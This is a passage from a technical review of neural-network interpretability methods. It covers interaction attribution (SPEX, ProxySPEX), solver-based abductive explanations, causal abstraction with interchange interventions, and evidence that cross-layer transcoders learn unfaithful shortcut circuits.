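2. Repeat the runs with shifted masks. Each shift reverses the sign of some coefficients, depending on which words are in their groups, so the pattern of signs in a bin identifies the group. SPEX takes the shifts from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from a noisy line, because the small coefficients in the same bin act as noise.
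3. Subtract each coefficient found from its bins in all three sortings. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so decode again until nothing new appears.
4. Use the resulting short list of groups and coefficients as a simpler model of the network, and calculate any desired interaction index from it.

In the main experiments, this took 21,504 model runs for 12 to 36 inputs and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000 inputs. Kang and colleagues measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the output under random masks that an explanation predicts. A value below zero means the explanation predicts worse than always guessing the average. They compared SPEX with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the outputs for masked inputs.

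| Task and model | Inputs | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about several articles, Llama-3.2-3B | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| Questions about several articles, Llama-3.2-3B | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| Questions about a passage, Llama-3.2-3B | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
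| Questions about a passage, Llama-3.2-3B | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

The test puts SHAP at a disadvantage because a random mask hides about half the words, while Shapley values only have to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full text and on an empty one. The comparison with LIME is fairer, and SPEX's advantage over LIME shrinks considerably on long question-answering prompts. On the longest passages, SPEX leaves almost half of the variation in the model's output unexplained.

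One case study used a trolley problem in which the trolley is rolling *away* from five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, got this wrong 92.1% of the time. The two occurrences of "trolley" had the most negative SHAP scores. SPEX found a negative interaction that combined those two words with "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues took as a sign that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the problem. Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but the interaction shows only that the four words together make the wrong answer more likely. For Llama-3.2-3B, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in a final sentence about pulling the lever without having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever.

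### Fewer runs, with decision trees

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity. If three words have a large joint effect, the pairs among them usually do too. When the researchers removed one word from a large interaction, the remaining group was also among the largest interactions more than 80% of the time on average.

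The method first runs the model on random masks, between 1,792 and 7,168 of them for a prompt of 128 sentences. It then trains boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the output from the mask. It calculates the trees' coefficients exactly and keeps only the largest; about 200 are enough. An optional last step refits these coefficients to the recorded outputs. On DistilBERT, the image-and-text model CLIP and Llama models of at most 8 billion parameters, the resulting approximation predicted masked outputs about 15% to 25% better than a weighted sum did.

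The trees can miss interactions such as XOR because they grow by splitting on one input at a time. Under random masks, neither XOR input changes the average output by itself, so neither gives a useful first split. The trees did poorly in simulations where groups of five inputs mattered but their subsets did not.

Thies and colleagues improved on this in May 2026 with ProxySHAP. ProxySPEX can take exponentially longer to extract coefficients as the trees get deeper, while ProxySHAP calculates the interactions of deep trees in polynomial time. It can also correct for the trees' errors by estimating the interactions in whatever they failed to fit. Across 54 datasets it had lower error than ProxySPEX, and it can handle thousands of factors. But the correction becomes unreliable for large groups. With n factors, correcting interactions of up to k of them should use far more than nᵏ⁻¹ runs, which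 is 10,000 for triples among 100 factors. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 factors.

### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads inside Llama-3.1-8B. They took three layers (96 heads) at a time, set random subsets of the heads to zero, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for each subset. The 5,000 ablations took about two and a half hours on one GPU. The researchers then used the estimated interactions to decide which heads to remove. The pruned models did better on new questions than models pruned with a weighted sum of the heads' separate effects, at every pruning level and in early, middle and late layers.

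Interactions accounted for much more of the variation in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Part of this may come from the experiment itself, because Butler and colleagues compensated for removed heads by scaling up the remaining heads in that layer, which changed how much those heads contributed. The scaling alone would not explain why the interactions grow with depth.

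### Reading a list of interactions

A list of interactions can be shorter than a list of single scores, but each entry is harder to read. For the longest film reviews, SPEX needed about 82 coefficients on average, while a single-score method gives a score to each of more than 1,000 words. However, a coefficient for five words describes an effect that changes sign each time one of those words is hidden, and converting it into dividends can produce a term for each of the 31 groups those words can form.

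Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues call interactions harder to parse than single scores. Sanchez and Yu (2026), who propose a grading scheme for explanation methods in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, also find that SPEX's interactions remain hard for researchers to interpret, and they note that its tests cover only a handful of datasets. Yu co-authored both SPEX and ProxySPEX.

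### Rules that guarantee the output

An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set of inputs. Their values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other inputs take, and removing any one of them loses that guarantee. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who is sneezing, has a headache, weighs 70 kg and is 40 years old. If the network predicts flu for every patient with both symptoms, and neither symptom is enough alone, then "sneezing and headache" is an abductive explanation.

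The switch with all inputs at 1 has two abductive explanations:

- c = 1 and a = 1
- a = 1 and b = 1

The first describes what the function does on this input, where c selects a. The second is equally valid but omits c. If b changes to 0, only the first remains. This improves on the Shapley values, which gave c credit only after that change.

Rules omit the amounts that scores include. At (1, 1), OR has two explanations, a = 1 and b = 1, so the rules distinguish it from AND, which needs both inputs. But the average also needs both inputs to guarantee an output of 1, so it has the same rule as AND, even though losing one input only halves its output.

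The standard algorithm starts with every input fixed, then frees them one at a time. After freeing each input, it uses a solver to check whether any values of the free inputs would change the prediction. If so, it fixes that input again. The resulting rule can depend on the order in which the inputs are tried. On the switch, trying b first leads to the rule with c and a, and trying c first leads to the rule with a and b.

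The guarantee also depends on how far the free inputs may vary, much as scores depend on a baseline. If the free pixels can take any value, the rule has to hold even when they are random noise. If they can change by only 5%, the rule usually needs fewer pixels, but it covers only near-copies of the image.

### How large a network the solvers can handle

The solver's task is hard because each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so the number of combinations to rule out can double with every neuron. Gomes and colleagues avoid some of this work by passing ranges of values through the network before calling the solver. In their small example, the two outputs are 1.4 and 0.4. Freeing the second input gives output ranges of 1.1 to 1.7 and 0.4 to 1.0. These do not overlap, so the prediction cannot change and the input can stay free.

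The deepest network tested on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, had six layers of eight neurons. The new method took 2,513 seconds to explain 20 images from this network, or about two minutes per image, while the older method took 9,171 seconds. On a smaller MNIST network, the new method was slower than the older one because of its extra calculations.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, explained image classifiers with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons and up to 3,072 inputs, with a limit of 10 to 15 minutes per explanation. The method they started from no longer finished once networks had about four layers. They recorded whether each neuron was on or off for the image, then either told the solver to try that state first or fixed the neuron in that state and added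 the state to the explanation as a condition. One variant fixed all neurons except those that switched when a small change to the image changed its class. With 200 neurons per layer, more of the runs timed out.

Unlike scores and ordinary abductive explanations, these explanations include the positions of the network's internal switches, which makes them long. An explanation for a network of this size can require 700 conditions, each involving thousands of pixels, and the formulas can fill megabytes. Kolárik and colleagues reply that other programs can summarise the formulas in seconds, for instance by showing how much one could darken each pixel without changing the class.

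Other logic-based methods give up exactness or restrict the network. *FAME* (2026) uses approximate ranges, which keep the guarantee but can leave unnecessary inputs in an explanation. Its tests include ResNet-2B, a small convolutional network for colour images. Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, converts a trained network into logic trees, but the network can have only one ReLU layer and needs 2ⁿ input nodes for n attributes, or over a million for twenty attributes. These networks are much simpler than language models. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 neurons in its MLP layers, and its attention heads are not piecewise linear, so a solver of this kind could only approximate them.

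### Combinations without an order of events

Interaction indices and abductive explanations depend only on how a function's output varies with its inputs, so two networks that compute the larger of two numbers in different ways get the same interactions and rules. Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a way to learn which combinations of inputs matter before studying how the model computes with them.

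Some researchers have applied the solvers to the network's internal components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits, subsets of a network's components that reproduce its behaviour, and uses a verifier to check them over whole neighbourhoods of inputs instead of samples. In the main experiments on small image networks, between 1% and 5% of the checks timed out at a limit of 45 seconds per query. This kind of guarantee covers the circuit's outputs but doesn't explain how its parts work together.

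Scoring groups of internal components has the same limitation. Suppose an early attention head finds a name and a later head copies it into the answer. Removing either head removes the answer, so the pair has the interaction score of an AND. Two heads that work independently would get the same score if the answer needed both their outputs to cross a threshold. Telling the cases apart requires changing the early head's output and checking whether the later head's output changes.

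## What causal theory requires of an explanation of a mechanism

Two attention heads can get the same attribution scores whether one feeds the other or they work in parallel. A structural causal model represents this difference using variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged.

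Let x be 1 if the prompt contains the name, E the early head's output, L the later head's output and Y the answer. If the later head copies from the early one, the functions are E = x, L = E and Y = L. If the heads work independently and the answer needs both, they are E = x, L = x and Y = E × L. With x = 1, the models give these answers:

| Intervention | Y if the later head copies the early one | Y if the heads are independent |
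|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| E = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E = 0 and L = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E = 0 and L = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first four rows cover every way of ablating the heads, and both models give the same result in each. Each head therefore has a Shapley value of ½ in both models, and the pair has an interaction index of 1. The last row is a joint intervention that removes the early head but keeps the later head's output at its usual value. The models give different results under this intervention, so no list of these scores could predict the result for both.

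*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example for integrated gradients. A network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One neuron computes 3 + 4, another computes 5 + 2, and each gets a score of 7. The scores don't show that changing the first number would affect only the first neuron. Geiger and colleagues consider this a limit on what one number per neuron can express, not a flaw in integrated gradients.

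A neural network is already a structural causal model, with its neurons as the variables and its weights and activation functions supplying the functions. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, there is a sense in which we know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but in a form that people cannot understand. What they want is a much smaller causal model that gives the same answers. (Their definition also allows variables that depend on each other in a loop, as in systems with feedback.)

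### Swapping activations between inputs

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a small causal model correctly summarises a large one. The small model is usually an algorithm that researchers think the network may implement. A map assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network and translates the activations there into values of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

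One hypothesis about a network that adds three numbers is that it computes (a + b) + c and stores the intermediate sum S = a + b at some location. An interchange intervention tests this by inserting an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. We first run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activation at that location. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), replacing the activation there with the recorded one. Without the swap, the network outputs 6. In the algorithm, the same swap changes S from 3 to 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should also output 12 after the swap.

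One such result isn't enough to show that the location holds a + b. If it held b + c instead, the swap would also give 12, as 1 + 11. Swapping from (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because a network that stores a + b still outputs 12, while one that stores b + c outputs 15. For numbers from 0 to 9, there are a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the network's outputs match the algorithm's on all of them, and on the corresponding swaps for c, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

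Researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs on which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap) / (pairs tested)

An accuracy of 50% may be no better than chance when the output is yes or no. Many swaps are also easy to pass because they should leave the output unchanged. Geiger and colleagues therefore looked separately at the swaps that should change it.

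They applied the method to a version of BERT trained to judge how two sentences are logically related. They hypothesized that the model works out how parts of the sentences, such as "angry baker" and "baker", relate and then combines the results. At each candidate location, they tried swaps for all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, and found that this algorithm matched the model on a substantial subset of the examples. They also trained probes, which are classifiers that try to read a piece of information from the activations. Probes could read the relation between the object phrases at almost every location tested, but the swaps worked at only a few, so the information was present in many places where the model did not use it in the way the algorithm required.

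Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search therefore rotates the activation space and swaps only some of the rotated coordinates. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes, the method keeps the network's weights fixed and learns the coordinates for which swaps best reproduce the algorithm's outputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The suspected algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these intermediate results in groups of neurons, but they did find them after rotating the activation space.

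### When removing one cause changes nothing

A more common experiment, which takes less work, is to remove one factor and see whether the output changes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects this practice to the philosopher David Lewis's theory that an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without the cause.

In a classic problem for the theory, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In the overdetermination case, both rocks hit at once. The bottle would have broken if only one had been thrown, so removing one throw at a time does not identify a cause. In the preemption case, Suzy's rock hits first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown, so removing her throw again makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks.

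Shapley values improve on single removals because they also count the effect of each throw when the other is absent. Each throw gets ½, as with any OR. But they get ½ each in both stories, even though only Suzy's rock broke the bottle in the second. To tell the stories apart, the model needs variables for what happens between the throws and the breakage:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit

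The bottle breaks = either rock hits

If we remove Suzy's throw while holding "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, false, the bottle does not break. No such combination of interventions makes the bottle's breaking depend on Billy's throw. Philosophers and computer scientists who study actual causation, or what caused a particular event, use joint interventions like this to identify Suzy's throw as the cause.

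A neural network may have a backup component that becomes active when another component fails. If the backup compensates for only part of the loss, ablating the first component shows that it matters, but the backup goes unnoticed until the first is gone. Mueller treats the backup attention heads found in language models as cases of preemption.

Effects in a network are usually continuous, but the same problem arises. Suppose B = min(1, A₁ + A₂), with A₁ and A₂ both at 0.9. Removing either one lowers B from 1 to 0.9, while removing both lowers it to 0. If researchers keep only components with an individual effect of at least 0.2, they will discard both. Mueller makes the general point that such cut-offs turn continuous effects back into yes-or-no causes.

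Mueller recommends ablating components where they are active and also activating them where they are not. When either of two components is enough to produce the output (an OR), ablating one while both are active has no effect, but activating one while both are inactive turns the output on. When both components are needed (an AND), ablating one turns the output off, but activating only one has no effect. To find backup components, researchers can ablate the components already found and search again. However, only testing every combination would guarantee a complete list, and there are far too many to test.

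It is unclear how often overdetermination hides components in practice. Redundancy is common in trained networks, but Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model where several components were active at once and each alone was enough to produce the effect. The effects of components that push the output in the same direction often add up, in which case removing one component is enough to detect it.

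### Influence along a chain

Each event in a causal chain can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. In an example that Mueller credits to the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the boulder did not make the hiker survive, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

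Causal dependence can also fail to be transitive when a network uses a simple threshold. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever B is above 0, and removing A lowers B from 3 to 2. B depends on A, and the answer depends on B, since setting B to 0 would change it. But removing A does not change the answer.

Mueller quotes conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which dependence does carry over from A through B to the output. This holds if A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to the output passes through B. Individual neurons and features rarely satisfy either condition, because many others affect B and many paths bypass it. The whole residual stream can be a bottleneck that every path passes through, but it is too large to interpret as one variable.

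If every component has to affect the output by itself, a circuit can omit the steps that produce an important intermediate result. Mueller examined an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. It contained a fourth-layer feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained what activated that feature. When Mueller searched for causes of the feature instead of causes of the output, he found a chain of features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. He also found features for numbers inside citations, which may have more to do with the chosen texts than with counting. Including every cause of every intermediate feature would make the graph unreadable, so Mueller recommends keeping some of them, using more varied texts to filter out the rest, and reading each edge as a claim about only the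 two components it connects.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction can test these structures, but the result depends on the map between algorithm and network. Rotations are relatively simple maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that solves it.

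The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions are the important ones. Every layer retains the whole input in some form, so a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute any variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the required output, so in effect it carries out the algorithm itself.

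Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the name. With a nonlinear map, it matched untrained Pythia models with random weights on 100% of swaps. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

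The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. In the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm whose intermediate step copies the first object. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear maps they trained were too small. Accuracy was also low when they tested the name-completion maps on names absent from the maps' training data; the maps had fitted the training names without capturing a general rule.

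### Many explanations of one network

Several explanations can pass the same test, even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search its circuits exhaustively, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, each circuit had 536 assignments of logic gates to neurons that fitted the activations.

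Méloux and colleagues got the same kind of result when they started from algorithms. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", as "a without b, or b without a", or by many other equivalent formulas. They tested two algorithms on the network and found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

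Some of this variety may reflect real redundancy in the network. If a network contains two subnetworks that can each compute XOR alone, a full account should include both. Different interpretations of one circuit are harder to reconcile, because they assign different functions to the same neurons. These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to language models. However, they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

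They suggest two responses. One is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. The other is to demand more of an explanation, for instance that it account for all the parts it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments, and it is unclear why one extra neuron should rule out an otherwise good explanation.

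### Restricting the map and testing new cases

Geiger and colleagues, in their 2025 reply to the theorem, accept that with unrestricted maps every network implements every suitable algorithm in a minimal sense. Such a match is still informative because it specifies how to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases, which an arbitrary map gives little reason to expect. For example, a child who solves the task with two pairs by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results should also be able to solve it with arrows after learning it with shapes and faces. They cite work in which linear maps helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

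Restricting the maps to linear ones blocks the theorem, but it assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that was stored nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store such variables nonlinearly.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., November 2026) describes a model that chooses between "is" and "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. The model has an added neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose this neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1).

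A linear map can treat the sum of these two numbers as one variable and their difference as another. Swapping the woman's sum into the man's sentence changes the sum from −3 to 1 and leaves the difference at −1. The two numbers become (0, 1), so the verb becomes "are". Gender now seems to control whether the verb is plural, although it normally has no such effect. This happens because the map connects a direction that only registers gender to one that changes the verb.

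Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They found examples in pretrained models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching the network under intervention is necessary for an explanation to be faithful, but not sufficient.

An explanation can match a network perfectly without simplifying it, since, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three safeguards against contrived maps: assigning each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once to expose interactions that single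 interventions miss. These safeguards make it harder for a contrived map to pass but do not rule one out.

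## Experiments on networks whose mechanism is known

Explanations of trained language models are hard to check because nobody has an independent account of the mechanism. When researchers set a network's weights by hand, they know the mechanism in advance and can compare an explanation with it step by step.

Early tools for these experiments focused on circuit discovery. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, uses transformers trained with interchange interventions so that a chosen circuit carries out a chosen algorithm, which makes them more like ordinary networks than Tracr's are. With both tools, researchers can check how many parts of the true circuit a search method finds. More recent experiments test the transcoders used to build attribution graphs.

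### A two-step computation explained as one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Neuron e outputs 1 when a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. Neuron f covers the opposite case, so e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which outputs 1 only when both pairs differ:

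i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each of the nine variables has its own direction in the residual stream, so one can remove any of them without disturbing the rest.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, none of its second-layer features was ever active, and eight first-layer features produced the outputs of both layers. These eight features form a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and they write the values of both layers directly. The other four detect that a pair matches and cancel the corresponding outputs.

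An attribution graph built from this transcoder would connect the inputs to i without passing through e, f, g or h. In the network, i depends on the inputs only through those four neurons, and setting them to zero between the layers always makes i zero. The same intervention would not change i in the transcoder, because the transcoder computes i directly from the first-layer features.

Per-layer transcoders, which use a separate transcoder for each MLP, also reconstructed the network perfectly, and they kept both steps. The second step took only e, f, g and h as input, and it became active only when the answer was true.

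### Why training favours the shortcut

Cross-layer transcoders skip layers because several layers of a trained model often reinforce the same feature, and a single transcoder feature that writes to all of them can replace a chain of near-copies. But the training objective rewards accurate outputs and few active features, so it does not distinguish a chain of copies from a real intermediate step.

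Once an early feature is active, the sparsity constraint does little to limit its writing to later layers. If the transcoder has a fixed number of active features per token, the extra outputs don't count toward that number. The more common design has a sparsity penalty that also grows with the length of a feature's concatenated output vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers has a concatenated length of √N, while N separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of N. For 25 layers, these lengths are 5 and 25.

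This argument does not fully explain the lookup table. On average over the 16 inputs, only 1.25 of the network's five neurons are active, compared with about two of the transcoder's features. This may be because Lange and colleagues standardised the activations before training, which turns an inactive neuron's output into a negative number that the transcoder still has to produce.

They suggest penalising the output vector for each layer separately, which would raise the penalty from √N to N, or letting a feature write only to the next few layers. They had not systematically tested either change. Another researcher who tried the separate penalty on a Qwen 3 model saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

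### Whether the mechanism matters when the output is right

One reader of the study objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the network on values other than 1 and −1. A lookup table can fail on such values. A simple table for this network sums four units such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), one for each input with a true answer, and matches i on all 16 inputs of 1 and −1. But with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network gives e = 2 and i = 1, while the table gives 0.

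Lange and colleagues agree that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but they think faithfulness requires more than that. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that uses the method taught in school would give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so testing them on new inputs would not show that they work differently.

The objection seems right for someone who only wants to forecast outputs. But people also use circuits to find out whether a model that answers a maths problem does the intermediate calculations or recalls a memorised answer. They need the circuit's steps to be correct even if its outputs always match the model's, and so does anyone who plans to change the model by editing one of those steps.

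### Signs of the shortcut in trained models

Lange and colleagues then looked for the same bias in GPT-2 small. They trained a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and roughly 12 to 15 of them active. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoder had similar numbers throughout, even though they had trained all its layers jointly to make the comparison fair.

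They also traced several dozen prompts (the write-up gives both 60 and 45) through Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly evenly with depth. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2 because the two transcoders came from different developers. One would also expect a shift towards early layers if the cross-layer transcoder were correctly merging chains of copies.

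One prompt uses the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer graph contains features for forms of the word "sell" and other features that promote present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the cross-layer graph, where the main features connect mostly to token detectors and always-active features in the first two layers.

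The per-layer graph therefore suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation, while the cross-layer graph suggests memorisation alone. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be right. The result on the made-up licence counts against it, since the model could not have memorised that text. But steering shows only that a direction can change the output, which the parasite features described by Sutter and colleagues can do without taking part in the normal computation.

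Evidence from a larger model is mixed. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features per token, and the division among layers was learned during training. The third layer received 13.8 features on average, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues connect the early surplus to the sparsity incentive that Lange and colleagues describe. Unlike in GPT-2, the number peaked in the middle, at 14.4 features in layer 16, where reconstruction is hardest. A comparison transcoder, trained with a penalty for departing from a target number of active features instead of a fixed number, peaked in the same layer.

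Zhuo and colleagues also measured how much of the influence in their attribution graphs passed through features instead of error terms, which stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Their method scored 0.617, compared with 0.577 when the number of features per layer was fixed. A higher score means that less of the computation is unexplained, but the lookup table would score 1 because it leaves no error.

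### A feature that the network does not have

Per-layer transcoders have fewer ways to be unfaithful because they must match the network after every layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which probably forces them to be the same algorithm. But Olah found an unfaithful transcoder even for a one-layer network.

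The network computes the absolute value of each input separately:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

In the basic training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder then learns almost exactly these two units for each input. Olah next replaced 5% of the data with copies of a single point p, in which the first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. The transcoder learned an additional feature:

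p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature is active on p and outputs p, so the transcoder can handle the repeated point with one active feature instead of three. The features for the three separate inputs rotated so that they were no longer active on p. Someone studying the transcoder would conclude that the network had memorised p, when only the transcoder had. Such features formed only when the data contained repetition and training penalised active features, and their strength depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the size of the penalty.

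Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, the dot product is 3, so the feature outputs 1 for each of the first three outputs, as the network does. If the first input drops to 0.5, the network outputs 0.5, 1 and 1, while the new feature by itself outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. So the transcoder matches the network's output at p but misrepresents what each output depends on. A linear attribution through the feature would attribute the first output to all three inputs, although that output depends only on the first input.

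The slopes reveal the error. A Jacobian is a table of the slope of every output with respect to every input. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the network's Jacobian has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, while the new feature puts λ in all nine places. Olah therefore added a penalty for the squared difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating this penalty in full would take too much computation for a large model. Multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. With the penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, although the features for the three separate inputs remained slightly rotated.

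Olah presents this as a preliminary result and points out two problems. A transcoder could match the slopes artificially by adding features with large weights and very negative biases, which change the slopes a lot while barely activating. Matching the slopes perfectly may also be the wrong goal for a real model, where each neuron helps represent several features. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian will also contain small effects from the other features those neurons help represent.

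### Slopes in trained models

We can compute the exact slopes of an MLP's outputs with respect to its inputs (its Jacobian) even when nobody understands what the MLP does. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used these slopes to check transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. In layer 22, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the two were identical up to scale.

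Nearly all of this agreement came from features whose input and output directions closely match those of a single neuron in the original MLP. These features made up about 9% of the dictionary but 64% of feature activations in that layer. On their own, they matched the MLP's slopes as well as the whole transcoder did, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. The remaining features were also less stable. When the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared in narrower dictionaries were neuron-like.

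Some mismatch is expected for the reason Olah gives. But in the late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched its slopes at least as well as the transcoder did, so having few active units does not fully explain the mismatch. In two cross-layer transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the shortcut hypothesis, but a feature that correctly combines the work of several layers might not resemble a single neuron either.

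### A language model with known neurons

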